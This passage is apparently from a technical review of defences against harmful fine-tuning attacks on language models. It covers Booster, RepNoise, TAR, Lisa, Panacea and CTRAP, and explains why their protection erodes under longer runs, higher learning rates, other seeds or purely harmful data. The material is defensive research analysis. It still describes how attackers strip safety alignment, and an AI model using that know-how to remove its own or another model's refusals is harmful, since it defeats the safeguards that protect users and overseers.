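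Two choices may also have put Booster at a disadvantage. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings for Vaccine, VAA, SDD and the unlearning method by comparing harmfulness and capability on validation data, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the last checkpoint of the training run. Booster is very sensitive to its penalty strength and inner step size, so searching over these settings might have produced a better version. They also applied Booster to models that already refused harmful requests, whereas Huang and colleagues started from pre-trained models.

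Neither point changes the result for an attacker who holds the weights, because a defence that works only with careful tuning and against mild attacks is not durable in that setting. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They ran each configuration with a single seed, used one harmful dataset, and used the capability questions both to choose some of the defences and to evaluate them. They also note that the attacks lasted only three epochs, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold under a longer attack.

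Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The rule is to plot the attacker's success against the number of attack steps and check that doubling the steps does not increase it. Booster's own results fail this check. When *n* doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 on SST2, which doubled both the steps and the harmful examples, the harmful score rose from 8.30 to 33.60.

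### The durability of TAR and RepNoise

Other defences at the alignment stage have the same problem. Qi and colleagues, who pointed out the overlap in the BeaverTails data, also repeated the published attacks on TAR and RepNoise under slightly different conditions. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary of the findings, a new random seed, a different implementation of the training code, or a change to the learning-rate schedule, prompt template or fine-tuning data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. These changes require no knowledge of the defence, and an ordinary developer could make most of them by accident.

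Rosati and colleagues had found some of RepNoise's limits themselves. RepNoise withstood one epoch on 10,000 harmful examples at the learning rates in their main results, but failed at 3 × 10⁻⁴, where the attacked model scored 0.74, about the same as an undefended one. Two epochs defeated it at learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and above. Rates over 8 × 10⁻⁴ ruined the model's text, so they would not be useful to an attacker.

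RepNoise's resistance to fine-tuning attacks varied with the random seed. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, it held for three epochs with one seed but failed within a single epoch with another. Rosati and colleagues did not average their main results over seeds because of this sensitivity, and they describe it as a limitation. A provider who tests one trained model therefore learns little about how well a model trained with a different seed would resist the same attack.

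Huang and colleagues knew of the results on TAR and RepNoise when they published Booster, but described them as failures in "some corner attack cases" and argued that research on alignment-stage defences should continue. That description looks too mild for TAR and RepNoise, since longer runs and different seeds are not unusual. The later results on epochs and learning rates suggest it would also be too mild for Booster.

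### Why a penalty on one short step wears off

Zloczower and colleagues argue that defences erode because they protect a model only near its released weights or along a short simulated attack, and continued training carries the model out of that region. Their evidence is the harmfulness of the attacked models, and they suggest a flat stretch of loss that ends in a steep slope as one possible mechanism. For Booster, a rough calculation that does not come from any of the papers shows how far the edge of this region might be from an actual attack.

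By the earlier estimate, one step of the default attack covers a distance of at most about 0.04, while Booster's simulated step covers 0.1.

The model's distance from its starting point after 2,000 steps depends on how well the steps line up. If they all pointed the same way, the distance would be about 82, which is 820 times the simulated step. If their directions were random, the steps would partly cancel and the distance would be about 0.04 × √2,000, or 1.8, which is still 18 times the simulated step. A real run lies somewhere in between.

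These figures are based on the assumption that weights typically move by close to the learning rate. If they moved by only a tenth of it, the lower figure would fall to about 0.18, still nearly twice the simulated step. The distance is proportional to the learning rate. At 10⁻⁴, where Antibody's protection begins to fail, a single step can cover 0.4, four times the step that Booster and Antibody both simulate.

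The drop in harmful loss over a short simulated step is a poor guide to the drop over a longer distance. Suppose that, in one model, harmful loss falls at a steady rate of 0.125 per unit of distance. In another, it starts falling at a rate of 0.1, but that rate rises by 0.5 for each unit travelled. Over a step of 0.1, both losses drop by 0.0125, so the two models have the same penalty and training on it does not favour either one. Over a distance of 2, the first loss drops by 0.25 and the second by 1.2.

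Much of an attack's movement goes into learning the customer's task, so the distance a model moves is not a direct measure of damage. Booster's measurements also suggest that the flat region extends well past the simulated step. In the default attack, harmful loss fell slowly over all 2,000 steps, although the model must have moved much further than 0.1 on any of these estimates. Alignment applies the penalty at 10,000 points along its path, which may flatten a wider area than any one step covers. The calculation therefore shows why the protection may not last, but it can't be used to predict when it will end.

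Simulating longer attacks, as TAR does, extends the protection but takes much more computation. Simulating a single longer step made Booster worse. However long the simulation, the attacker chooses the length of the real attack after seeing the defended model. Zloczower and colleagues give this as their reason for rejecting the objection that a defender could simply train for longer.

### How Adam cancels small gradients

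The optimizer is another reason for the penalty to wear off, especially when all the data is harmful. Adam divides the average of a weight's recent gradients by the root of their average square, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves its steps unchanged.

For example, suppose a weight receives a gradient of 0.02 at every step of a purely harmful attack. Adam divides the average gradient by the root of the average squared gradient. Both are 0.02, so the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate. If Booster's alignment had cut the gradient to 0.002, the ratio would still be 1 and the weight would move just as far. With plain gradient descent, the smaller gradient would move the weight a tenth as far as the larger one.

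Ordinary examples change the result. Suppose their gradients on the same weight alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, while the harmful push stays at 0.02. The average gradient is still about 0.02, but the root of the average square is now about 0.102, so the weight drifts in the harmful direction at about 20% of the learning rate. With a harmful push of 0.002, it drifts at about 2%. The drift still falls tenfold because the root of the average square depends mostly on the ordinary examples, whose gradients Booster has not reduced.

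This argument, which is also an independent one, depends on three assumptions:

- Booster shrinks all harmful gradients in roughly the same proportion. If it shrank the steady push but not the variation between harmful examples, Adam would not cancel the benefit completely.
- The gradients stay well above the tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the divisor.
- In a mixed attack, ordinary examples affect the same weights as harmful ones.

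Tests on purely harmful data roughly agree with the prediction. In the CTRAP evaluation, Booster did better than SFT only in the two smallest attacks, which used 100 and 200 harmful examples. Zloczower and colleagues also attacked with purely harmful data, and the model became more harmful in all 12 runs on Booster. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Booster's protection seemed to be gone once half the data was harmful.

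Booster's small advantage at 100 and 200 examples is larger than the argument predicts if the cancellation is exact. It could come from firmer refusals before the attack, or from harmful gradients that differ enough between examples for some of the shrinkage to remain. Purely harmful data also puts more harmful examples into each step, so these tests would favour the attacker even without Adam. Running the same harmful-only attack once with Adam and once with plain gradient steps would separate this effect from Adam's cancellation. If the cancellation is responsible, the penalty should protect much better with plain gradient steps.

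Adam's rescaling may also help explain why, for equal numbers of harmful examples, the longer runs had higher scores. With plain gradient steps, spreading the same harmful examples over twice as many steps would halve their share of each step and leave their total effect about the same. Adam partly restores the size of each step, so spreading the examples out can increase their total effect. The additional ordinary training could also have weakened the refusals by itself.

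### Adding a defence during fine-tuning

The defenders' main answer is to add another defence in the fine-tuning stage, where the provider still controls the training. Researchers have combined Booster most often with Lisa. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple version that only alternates between phases of training on the alignment dataset and on the customer's data. This reduced the effect of harmful examples, but when the alignment phases were too short, training became unstable and the model lost some of its safety.

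They fixed this with a proximal term, a penalty for moving away from a reference point. In its usual form, the loss in each phase gains the term

(*ρ*/2) ‖*w* − *w̃*‖²,

where *w̃* is the set of weights at which the previous phase ended. The gradient of this term is *ρ* times the distance from *w̃*, so the pull back towards *w̃* grows as the weights move away. Here *ρ* is a separate setting from the limit of the same name in Vaccine. Their mathematical analysis shows that *ρ* must be large enough for training to converge. A larger value also leaves less room to learn the customer's task.

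The proximal term gives a plausible reason for Lisa and Booster to work well together. If the data gives a constant gradient of length *G*, the proximal term balances it when the weights are a distance *G*/*ρ* from its anchor. With *ρ* = 0.01, the value in Booster's evaluation, that distance is 5 for a gradient of length 0.05 and 0.5 for one of length 0.005. Adam changes how quickly the weights reach the balance point but doesn't move it, because the total gradient there is zero. The size of the harmful gradient, which Adam otherwise cancels, would therefore affect how far the weights move. This is speculative, because real gradients change along the way and a phase may end before the weights reach the balance point.

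Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with Booster and then fine-tuned it with Lisa on GSM8K, with 10% harmful data.

| Fine-tuning examples | Booster, harmful score | Lisa, harmful score | Booster+Lisa, harmful score | Booster, accuracy | Lisa, accuracy | Booster+Lisa, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.60 | 4.40 | 1.40 | 13.70 | 8.60 | 9.70 |
| 1,000 | 9.50 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 18.10 | 11.80 | 13.60 |
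| 1,500 | 18.10 | 9.10 | 2.10 | 19.00 | 14.40 | 15.40 |
| 2,000 | 38.50 | 9.80 | 2.00 | 21.30 | 16.10 | 16.10 |

At 2,000 examples, Booster combined with Lisa has a harmful score of 2.00, compared with 38.50 for Booster alone. The combination's score hardly changes between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, while Booster's quadruples. Much of this stability comes from Lisa, whose score without Booster is also flat over that range. Adding Booster lowers Lisa's score by about seven or eight points.

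Adding Lisa to Booster lowers accuracy on Llama2-7B. The combined model solves 16.1% of the mathematics problems at 2,000 examples, compared with 21.3% for Booster alone and 19.3% for undefended SFT. Stronger models did not show a similar loss. With 1,000 examples, adding Lisa raised accuracy on Gemma2-9B from 58.4% to 61.1% and lowered it on Qwen2-7B from 70.0% to 69.1%. In the *Antibody* rerun, with 20% harmful data, the combination again lowered accuracy on Llama2-7B, by about four points, and changed the other two models' accuracy by less than two. Booster had done worst in replication on Gemma2-9B with GSM8K, and adding Lisa cut the harmful score there from 22.13 to 1.15.

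It is uncertain whether Booster+Lisa's score stays flat on other tasks. Huang and colleagues varied *n* for the combination only on GSM8K and only up to 2,000 examples. On SST2, Lisa's own score rose from 10.60 to 51.50 as *n* grew to 2,500, so Lisa may do much less to keep the combination stable there. The most useful further tests would be one of Booster+Lisa on SST2 at 2,500 examples and another at higher learning rates.

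Lisa also adds overhead to every customer's job, although Booster's evaluation found only extra memory use and no measurable extra time. The lack of extra time suggests that the alignment phases replace some steps on the customer's data, which could also explain the lower accuracy on Llama2-7B. The provider has to keep a suitable alignment dataset and use Lisa's training procedure for every customer, including those who upload no harmful data.

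Another approach is to repair the model after fine-tuning. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models aligned with Vaccine, RepNoise and SFT on 10% harmful data. All three became more harmful with more steps, though the Vaccine and RepNoise models did so more slowly. They concluded that alignment alone may not be able to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. Adding random noise to the fine-tuned weights made the model safer but reduced its accuracy on the customer's task, to 0.7% at the strongest noise level.

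Their method, Panacea, looks for a better change to the weights. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly computes a short step that raises harmful loss as fast as possible, and trains the model so that this step would raise it a lot. When training ends, the provider adds the last such step to the weights permanently. This is close to the reverse of Booster, which computes a step that lowers harmful loss, trains the model to reduce the step's effect, and then discards the step. Wang and colleagues report that Panacea reduced average harmful scores by up to 21.2 points without lowering accuracy. It needs three gradients at each fine-tuning step, where SFT needs one, so it also adds computation to every job.

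Lisa, Panacea and the second stage of Antibody don't help once an attacker holds the weights, because they change the provider's training procedure and an attacker who runs the training can leave them out. The only protection left is what alignment put into the weights. CTRAP tries to make the model collapse under harmful training, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Zloczower and colleagues' attack on Zephyr at the highest learning rate, the CTRAP model's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.
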